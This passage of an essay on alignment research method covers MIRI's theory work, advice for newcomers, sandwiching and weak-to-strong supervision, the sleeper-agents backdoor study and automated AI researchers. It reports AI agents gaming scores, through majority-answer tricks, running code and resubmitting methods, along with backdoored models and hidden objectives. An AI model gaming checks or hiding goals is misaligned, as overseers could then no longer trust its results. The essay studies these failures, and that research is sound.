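The computer receives no score from the outside world for diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check how they are bonded. It would also have to keep the same goal after replacing its theory of atoms with one about protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write that program, and Soares concluded that some basic concepts were missing. In his view, a researcher makes progress by describing a method that would work in principle, even if no real computer could run it.

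This is very close to the obstacle that Christiano and colleagues reached six years later, when the breaker described a predictor whose model of the world doesn't include diamonds. Two different ways of working led to the same question, which makes it more likely that the difficulty is real. But the two results aren't fully independent, since Christiano and colleagues point out that many researchers had described similar problems in the previous ten years.

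Soares also argues that testing can't replace this kind of understanding. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a regular electrical signal. One of the circuits it found did so by acting as a radio that amplified the signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had used a simulated circuit board that included only what they considered relevant, they would not have discovered this possibility.

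His historical examples are less convincing. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play it perfectly, and it took another 46 years to build a program that could beat the world champion. But people in 1836 already knew what it meant to win at chess, so Poe had a success criterion even though he lacked a method.

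Probability is a better example. For hundreds of years, philosophers and mathematicians who tried to make their ideas about uncertainty precise ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject sound foundations. Designers of AI systems now routinely rely on those foundations. But Soares lists only people who succeeded, so his examples don't show how often such attempts succeed.

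*What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research by a former OpenAI employee, calls MIRI's work of this period "deconfusion". Soares was still simplifying problems in the same way in 2022, when he returned to the diamond problem in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* while questioning a plan to make AI systems truthful. He asked how anyone would make a system truthful, and what would keep it truthful once it became much more capable.

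### From a vague idea to a precise one

In 2022, John Wentworth wrote down the principles he uses when people ask what he thinks of their project ideas, as they regularly do. The first is to work on the field's most important problems, which he calls Hamming problems after Richard Hamming. He already thought, as in his later story about Carol, that alignment researchers mostly fail by looking for ways around the hard parts. In his description, which he concedes isn't the most charitable, some decide there isn't time to solve them, and others go into recruiting in the hope that somebody else will.

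Hamming wouldn't have called a problem important unless someone had a reasonable way to attack it. Wentworth says nearly the opposite, that a problem that looks fairly solvable probably isn't one of the hard parts. One commenter said a hard part might be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. Another agreed with the principle but thought the field's most neglected problems were influencing policy and writing human values into software by hand. Someone else replied that they couldn't see writing values by hand doing much good.

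Once a researcher has a problem, Wentworth wants her to have an intuitive story about what she is looking for. He describes a project based on the idea that some neural networks consist of modules, each doing a lot internally but only narrowly connected to the rest of the network. If so, many changes inside a module should leave the network's behavior the same. The project therefore looked for networks that keep working when their parameters change slightly.

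A reader noticed, just by thinking about it, that this argument needed at least one more step. The whole network also counts as a module, and people can change its insides in many ways too. Splitting it in two adds a requirement about what passes between the halves, which might leave fewer workable settings.

Wentworth wants researchers to derive their concepts instead of assuming them. Some interpretability researchers look at how the parts of a network connect, others look at directions in its activations, and each group tends to miss what the other could see. He suggests changing one recognisable thing in the training environment and seeing what changes inside the network. The researcher would learn how the network represents that thing without deciding beforehand where to look.

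The last step is to make the idea operational, which means defining it precisely enough to prove things about it or test it. Wentworth thinks this step has most of the value and most of the difficulty. In his work on abstraction, he started with examples and a rough idea that an abstraction keeps only the information that matters far away. Most of the work then went into finding a definition that fitted all the examples and let him prove the rough idea. He counts such a result as progress, although nobody could have specified it at the start.

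He warns that people can take this last step too early. Some researchers stay abstract and never define anything. Others quickly adopt whatever definition is available, and he thinks they should spend longer deriving their concepts first. Someone who has just heard the usual advice to choose a well-defined problem seems more likely to make the second mistake.

One reader added that a good definition doesn't always exist, and that researchers can become so attached to a neat one that they overlook what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when no definition works, the concept was usually confused to begin with. Another participant described how people can formalise what is easy to formalise, then ignore the rest, then decide that the rest doesn't matter, and finally deny that it exists. Theorists who avoid metrics can therefore still fall into the streetlight effect, by studying only what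 is easy to formalise.

### Advice for people who want to try

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) makes the same complaint about mathematics in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, posted in November 2025. He thinks people who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical questions are stumbling around under the streetlight, because minds are large, complicated and strange, and researchers have to think about them directly.

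He doesn't particularly recommend the work. He thinks stopping companies from making AI more capable is more important, and that making people more intelligent would be a better investment than trying to solve alignment now. His advice is for those who want to try anyway, and he says he wrote it quickly, without evidence or caveats. He spent about a decade on the problem and has mentored others, with what he calls unknown success.

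Benson-Tilsen warns newcomers that the most important problems tend to be illegible, roughly in Wei Dai's sense. People who work on them should therefore expect less funding and mentoring, and fewer jobs and collaborators. They can partly make up for this by also doing some legible work. He advises them to avoid unnecessary sacrifices and keep a way out.

He would also much rather people admit that the sacrifice is too great than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard parts. He tells readers that they may not be cut out for this research, and that this is fine.

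His most concrete advice is to play the builder-breaker game five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. A newcomer might break five proposals, do something else for a while, invent one or two of her own, then break those and more from the literature. He advises beginners to practise mostly on complete proposals for useful and safe AI, because if they work on a single component, they won't learn to recognise what he calls shell games, in which a difficulty seems to disappear but has only moved to another part of the design.

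A mentor who follows the usual advice would give a beginner the component, since it is smaller and easier to test. Benson-Tilsen is trying to teach beginners to recognize the difficulties that complete proposals share. A beginner who has worked out why ten complete proposals fail won't have built anything, but she may have noticed the same difficulty in most of them.

When an idea fails, he wants the researcher to find the fundamental reason and generalise boldly from it. She might claim that no proposal can work without a certain property, then try to refute that claim too. For example, someone who studied a chess program and found it too simple to teach her much about minds could ask whether the same is true of anything that isn't like a mind. Such claims will often be wrong, but he thinks a bold hypothesis is better than none. He also tells people to notice when they hope an idea is good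 because it would bring them funding or recognition.

He advises newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned but to defer to them as little as possible, especially about background assumptions. He has seen people go for years without questioning an assumption that determined everything else they did. But he is just as impatient with newcomers who ask "alignment to what?" because it is the easiest assumption to question, and who stop listening to what someone in the field is trying to tell them. He recommends very little reading, because he thinks the field has failed to state its problems well and has no list of them.

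He therefore suggests that mentors give very motivated students firm advice that is as abstract as possible, so that they have room to find new ways of thinking. He compares this to coaching a climber, where the coach shouldn't tell the climber where to put her foot but might tell her to try a greater variety of methods. He also advises mentors to consider what general rule a student will take from a specific instruction. If they tell her to trust a certain person on an important question, she will learn to trust someone else's answer, which is usually the wrong lesson.

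Interpretability mentors do almost the reverse by giving a newcomer a project and a published result to compare with her own. A mentor who knows which projects work can save a student months by choosing one for her. But if nobody knows how to solve the problem, as Benson-Tilsen believes, a mentor who chooses the project may only pass on the approach that has failed so far. Abstract advice is very hard to evaluate, however, because a student who gets nowhere can't tell whether the advice was bad, the problem was too hard or she wasn't suited to it.

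### Three trainees choose a project

Some newcomers have tried to start with the most important problem. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe their first three weeks in MATS, where Wentworth mentored them. They wrote "alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and drew a branch for each problem that makes it hard, then further branches for the problems that make those hard. Each drew a tree separately before they merged the results. Many branches ended at an important concept, such as agency or value, that nobody could define.

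Their first project was to find a general method for defining such concepts. They planned to test it on simpler ones, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, by asking people to apply it and seeing how well they did. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they decided the project was bad. Their second project was to improve information theory with ideas from recent work on logic and probability. They dropped it when Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment and they didn't have a good one.

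Garrett and colleagues blame both failures on a lack of contact with reality. The first project would have had little such contact, and only through other people's opinions, which they suspect would have made it very hard to stay on course. They now regard it as a bad sign if technical alignment research looks a lot like psychology or academic philosophy. Benson-Tilsen would presumably disagree, since he tells newcomers to question what truth, goodness and concepts are.

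Wentworth had called the first project the best he had heard yet, which excited them. They later explained in a coded footnote that it was among the first he had looked at and that the others were even worse. A newcomer who relies on a mentor's opinion for feedback should find out what the mentor is comparing her work with.

For their third project, they planned an experiment to see which of a language model's weights change when it is rewarded for good results during training. This kind of training seems to make a model act more like an agent that pursues goals. After three weeks, they had taken up much of the usual advice while still trying to aim at a core problem. Their new rules were to get fast feedback, to know what success would look like, and not to avoid the hard problem.

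A reader doubted that the experiment would help the trainees recognise agency. Training would change the model's abilities, its goals and much else at the same time, and nobody could say which changes had to do with agency. The reader compared it to studying the silicon atoms in an early calculating machine to learn how it divides, without knowing about transistors or how to do division on paper. One of the trainees replied that they could undo the changes in one part of the model at a time and see how its behaviour changed, for instance which chess moves it made. This would produce data, but the trainees still wouldn't know how to recognise agency in it, and they had abandoned their first project without solving that problem.

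This is one team's opinion of its own ideas after three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how such projects usually turn out. But the rejected ideas did get some quick criticism. The second project ended when Yudkowsky asked one question and the trainees saw, without needing an experiment, that they couldn't answer it.

### Whether reasoning without experiments goes astray

Skeptics of this kind of research think criticism isn't enough. When people reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 12% chance (0.90²⁰).

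If a breaker catches half of the mistakes and the builder corrects them, each step has a 95% chance of being right, and the argument's chance rises to 36%. If the breaker catches nine mistakes in ten, it rises to 82%. But when both players accept the same false assumption, the breaker may catch almost nothing, while an experiment might reveal that the assumption is false.

One critic of MIRI's methods thought that anyone who dismisses a simple approach to safe AI should first show it failing, ideally with a program in which a toy agent misbehaves. Physicists moved beyond Newton because they had data that contradicted his theory. Theorists who complicate an idea before they have seen the simple version fail will probably add the wrong complications. Another critic, replying to *MIRI's Approach*, asked why developers couldn't test safety long before AI systems became superintelligent, by starting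 with a hundred childlike systems, keeping the safest designs and improving them as the systems became more intelligent.

The vault example is one reply to this proposal. The translator and the imitator behave identically in every case that people can check, so a developer who kept the safest-looking designs could end up with either. Soares agrees that extensive testing is essential, but thinks people also need to know why a system works. Both replies show that some mistakes would get past the tests, but neither shows that theorists will find the right explanation.

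In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that there would be no big theoretical insights and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time. Even if a scheme succeeded on paper, he expected that getting it to work in practice would take far more effort than inventing it.

MIRI's record is an obvious source of evidence, but it is easy to misread. In December 2020, Soares wrote that one of its research efforts had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update that he meant the engineering-heavy work it began in 2017. Its main theoretical programme, on agent foundations, had started in 2013.

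In the update, MIRI was pessimistic about theory too. It said that the whole field, including its own researchers, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent. Although MIRI was disappointed in its own approach, it didn't conclude that measurable work would have done better, and it thought most other alignment researchers were avoiding the core difficulties.

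In a note to the update, a MIRI employee named Lisa disagreed with the change of priorities. She argued that research was what the organisation did best over the longer term, and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards, along with more experimental work.

Other people still see promise in the theory. A former OpenAI employee, writing in *What just happened?*, is now excited about agent foundations as a way to align the neural networks that companies will build anyway without first understanding intelligence. *What just happened?* also argues that practical research can drift from its original problem. Several researchers had developed theories about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the writer's view, their later engineering work, training models on human feedback, soon had little to do with those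 theories and closely resembled the work of someone trying only to make AI more capable. Christiano has defended that work. If the criticism is right, researchers can have plenty of feedback about whether a model is improving and still not know whether they are working on the original problem.

Benson-Tilsen is lukewarm about agent foundations. Discussing his advice with readers, he compared aligning advanced AI to getting to the moon from ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like making better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. Agent foundations is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which leads to calculus and then rocket trajectories, but only after a very long time. He thinks something else would work better, but admits he doesn't know what. When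 a reader suggested that he debate this with people who do such research, he was willing but expected it to be frustrating because his own position was mostly a guess about method.

MIRI's lack of results might mean that its method doesn't work, or only that the problem is hard and very few people have tried. Its research team had three members when Soares described the method in 2015. A commenter on the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and thought many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

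The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never gave up their older notions of space and time. On this view, progress could still come suddenly, and the best way to speed it up is to find more people who start from different assumptions. These people would also make better breakers, because they would be more likely to notice a mistake everyone else had accepted.

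## Turning a vague safety problem into a well-defined one

A more experienced researcher can start from a vague worry, work out a smaller question that has a test, and give that question to a newcomer, who then doesn't have to choose between an ill-posed problem and whatever benchmark is available. On this view, defining the problem takes most of the skill, and the usual advice to choose well-defined problems is good for beginners as long as somebody has defined the problem carefully. Perez already works this way when he scopes a project for a first-time researcher.

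An experienced researcher begins by stating the worry plainly enough that someone could disagree with it. She then looks for a smaller problem that she can study now and that keeps what makes the original problem difficult. She chooses a test for the smaller problem, imagines a perfect score on it, and asks what could still go wrong in the original. She often finds that she needs a different smaller problem.

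The machine learning researchers who argued in 2022 for starting with a metric call a good smaller case a "microcosm". Their example is a racing bicycle designer, who might begin in a wind tunnel, where conditions are simpler than on a road but similar enough for the designer to learn something useful. They warn that other simplified problems leave out too much of the difficulty, including some gridworlds, which are toy worlds where an agent moves between squares. If a programmer has marked the dangerous squares, for instance, researchers learn little from an agent that avoids them about a model that must work out for itself what is dangerous.

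One of their main examples of a good microcosm is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Methods that sorted these photographs well usually did well at other visual tasks too, and some later helped with speech and text. Researchers knew that the small problem resembled the larger ones because they had tried the methods on both. Alignment researchers who worry about future systems can't yet test their methods on those systems, but they can check whether a result holds on something one step closer to the real problem, such as a larger model or a test that nobody has optimised for.

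### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

A common worry is that people will rely on AI systems that know more than they do and won't notice when the systems are wrong. Nobody can measure this directly for a system that knows more than everyone, because nobody could check its answers.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed studying a smaller case of the problem, an approach researchers call sandwiching. They choose a subject on which a model knows more than non-experts but experts can still judge its work. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check those answers. For example, people with no medical training might question a model about a diagnosis, and doctors would mark the result. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried the design in 2022.

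Sandwiching preserves much of the difficulty, because the supervisors still lack expertise, and it produces a score. But in the real problem, no experts are more capable than the model. A method might work in the experiment only because experts have already written down what the non-experts need to look up. A model that is merely unreliable is also easier to supervise than one that is trying to mislead people.

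Researchers still recommend this kind of test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute propose trying out new supervision methods on tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't. They also suggest using research projects finished after a model's training data ends, since people know the results and the model can't have memorised them.

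Other researchers replace the people with models. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a larger model is trained on those labels. The metric, "performance gap recovered", is the fraction of the gap between the small model's performance and the larger model's potential that this training closes. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would be right 90% of the time if it were trained on correct labels. If the larger model is right 67% of the time after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 7 of the 30 points, so the metric is about 0.23.

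In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that this was also the best score two researchers reached in seven days of tuning earlier methods on a set of chatbot replies. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. In the invented example, a score of 0.97 would mean being right about 89% of the time.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on a production model at Anthropic. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method properly, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

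The agents also found ways to score well without addressing the worry. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Some of these tricks also succeeded on the harder questions that the researchers had kept back to test generalisation. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, which suggests that thinking hard about a test won't reveal everything it leaves out.

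### Choosing which failure to build

A definition can also settle what an experiment will demonstrate. The sleeper agents project, which Perez worked on at Anthropic, tested whether standard safety training removes bad behaviour that a model already has. The researchers needed a "model organism", a model that they deliberately give a fault, and had to decide what the fault would be.

Perez says that Evan Hubinger, a colleague on the project, spent a week thinking about what kind of model organism to demonstrate, and that this was partly how they arrived at sleeper agents. The project took up much of Perez's attention for six to twelve months, so a week was between 2 and 4% of that time. Perez suggests that researchers who want to influence policy should talk to people who know what policymakers would find convincing.

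In the experiments, safety training in some cases failed to remove hidden goals or backdoors (behaviours that appear only when triggered). This clearly answered a question that had been hard to study. But the team had put the behaviour there, so the result can't show how often models would develop such behaviour by themselves, or whether it would then be equally hard to remove. The result gives people who expected safety training to catch any hidden fault a good reason to reconsider, but it doesn't give one to people who doubt that models will develop hidden goals in the first place.

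Before starting a project, Perez looks for such gaps by writing two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sending them to people whose judgement he respects. He says the most useful reply at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. A junior researcher can also write the two pages, but she may know fewer people who would tell her this.

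### Questions for specialists in other fields

UK AISI tries to define many safety problems at once. Its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, publishes lists of questions for specialists in established fields, who may know little about AI safety. The fund offers researchers in any discipline up to £1 million, and has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. UK AISI counted more than 800 applications in the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

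UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list for people who study mathematically how systems learn from examples, explains why some general worries matter and breaks them into smaller questions. For instance, developers worry that a model will lose its safety training when somebody trains it further. The smaller questions are how quickly models forget safety constraints and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate. A theorist can work on these without an opinion about superintelligence. A proof would still depend on which constraints she chose and how she measured forgetting, and a model that kept all those constraints might be unsafe in some other way.

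Another question on the list is what statistic would indicate whether a model is hiding an objective different from the one in its training. This question is less exact than it sounds, because to check that the statistic works, a theorist would need models that she already knew had hidden objectives. She could build them, as the sleeper agents team did, but she would still have to find out whether the statistic also detects hidden objectives that nobody built in. The hard part of the original question has moved into testing the statistic, much as in the shell games that Benson-Tilsen warns beginners about.

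The list is more careful about debate between AI systems. Theorists have proposed versions in which a model would be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000 and the model makes a million decisions, it will be dishonest about 100 times. That may be fine for correcting spelling, but not where one bad decision could be a disaster. Some of the proofs also assume that training has come close enough to a stable end point. UK AISI therefore also asks how to limit what a model can do in the cases where it might be dishonest, and how to tell whether training has come close enough. Theorists who work on the original problem can then see what its solution wouldn't cover.

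UK AISI still has to decide which worries to turn into well-defined problems. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. But *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* concedes that many of the alignment questions are about debate and similar methods, and says the institute wants to describe other areas in as much detail. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, works there. People naturally write the best questions about what they know best, but an outsider who picks from the list also takes on their priorities, though the fund accepts proposals on unlisted problems. The number of applications shows that specialists will take up alignment questions when somebody explains them, but it will be some years before anyone can judge how useful the answers are.

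### Automated researchers and ten scored problems

Once progress on a problem can be scored, AI systems can now do much of the remaining work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten faults that already had public benchmarks. Teams of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. The agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

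Each fault had three to five benchmarks. If training closed half the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one, the method scored 50% on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks would get 57% on an ordinary average but only 40% on this one, and a zero on any benchmark would make the combined score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

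For each fault, the researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the fault in almost all of the open-ended simulated conversations used as a further check. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over. That could be a reason to use several different tests when defining a problem.

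Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and the people closed 20%.

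The people couldn't test their ideas and revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 3 points each, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. That could explain a small gap, but not one of 65 points. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

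The agents could start immediately because other people had already turned each worry into a specific behaviour. The table shows four of these behaviours, with an example of what each leaves out.

| Worry | Behaviour that the benchmarks score | Something they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Saying what the model privately knows is false when someone pressures it | A model that misleads people without any pressure |
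| Sycophancy | Giving way to a belief that the user has stated | Advice that flatters a user who hasn't stated a belief |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | Slowly gaining influence through actions that everyone permits |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | An exploit that the scorer also mistakes for success |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also note that a new or rare fault may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes.

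In a smaller trial, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to produce training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had received some alignment training before the trial, and the score doesn't measure other faults.

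The researchers propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. People's ideas for methods may matter less than expected. Chen and colleagues started some agents from a researcher's idea, and these did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong work, though, giving each agent a different broad direction had helped a good deal.

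### When nobody supplies the score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

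The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering almost without help, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing servers, but their judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, many of them hand-made or synthetic, and moved on to weaker ideas when the ambitious ones failed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that an agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no such signal could work.

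The agents also had AI reviewers, and the one built into their setup rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Knowing what a detector is for evidently wasn't enough, because an agent still has to decide which data to try it on and what would count as convincing evidence.

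The study covered two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models and more papers.

Both studies used Opus 4.8, but they aren't a controlled comparison because their standards were very different. Chen's agents had to improve a small model, while Kirgis's had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Chen's agents could also learn from a long series of quick scores, but this difference is hard to separate from the effect of having a well-defined problem, which makes such scores possible.

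Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would write an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the engineering turned out to be easy.

OpenAI divides the work between people and machines similarly. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed someone to step in at least once.

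OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. It admits that some of its figures, such as the amount of code researchers write, are easy to collect but have an uncertain relationship to research progress. It says that measuring progress more directly would be more useful but is harder.

### Where the freed effort goes

Wen and colleagues argue that if agents can solve scored problems cheaply, people should leave those problems to them. Each hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. The difference in price supports their argument. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting computing time for its experiments. At those rates, if a person needed 100 hours for a problem and an agent needed 300,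 the person would cost $15,000 and the agent $1,200.

People would still have plenty to do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main limit on progress. Someone also has to decide what the scores mean together, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the hardest tasks in alignment. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. It would stay at 10% even if agents produced another hundred studies that shared the assumption.

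But researchers may also do more scored work when it becomes easier, as people often do with other tasks. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August 2026 as agents became more common, although the company also had more computing power. The large study of scientific papers found that researchers used AI methods most often on topics with plenty of data. Neither finding shows that researchers neglected open questions as a result, or suggests that they automatically moved to them.

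The selection model based on Wentworth's essay gives a reason to expect the opposite. In its invented example, 70% of the people working on the measurable problem had visible output each year, and the core problem's share ended at 13.5%. If agents raised that 70% to 95% and nothing else changed, the core problem's share would fall to about 8%.

The outcome depends on whether funders notice that results now take much less work to produce. If they kept only 50% of the people with visible output on the measurable problem, instead of 80%, the core problem's share would be about 27%. A funder who knows that an agent could have produced a result over a weekend has good reason to ask applicants for something else. Conference organizers have the same reason, although reviewers with hundreds of extra papers to read may rely even more on scores.

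Wen and colleagues expect people to put more of their effort into designing tests, which would make defining problems more valuable. It might also lead people to assume that every worry can be turned into a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will probably design their own metrics eventually. A flaw in one of these metrics might be harder for people to spot, and would affect all the research that used it.

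The change is awkward for newcomers, because mentors used to give them scoped projects that agents can increasingly do for a few dollars an hour. A newcomer can still do such a project for practice, as students still prove known theorems, but it may no longer be a useful contribution or help her get a job.

A mentor could instead ask a beginner to define the problem herself and use AI agents to test her definition. She would write a test for some safety concern, let a team of agents work on improving their scores for two days, and then look at how they did it. If they had used a trick such as choosing the most common answer, she would know that her test was flawed, and she could fix it and try again the same week. Until now, she might have needed months to discover that she had chosen a poor test. The agents would be much less help in judging whether she had chosen the right concern.
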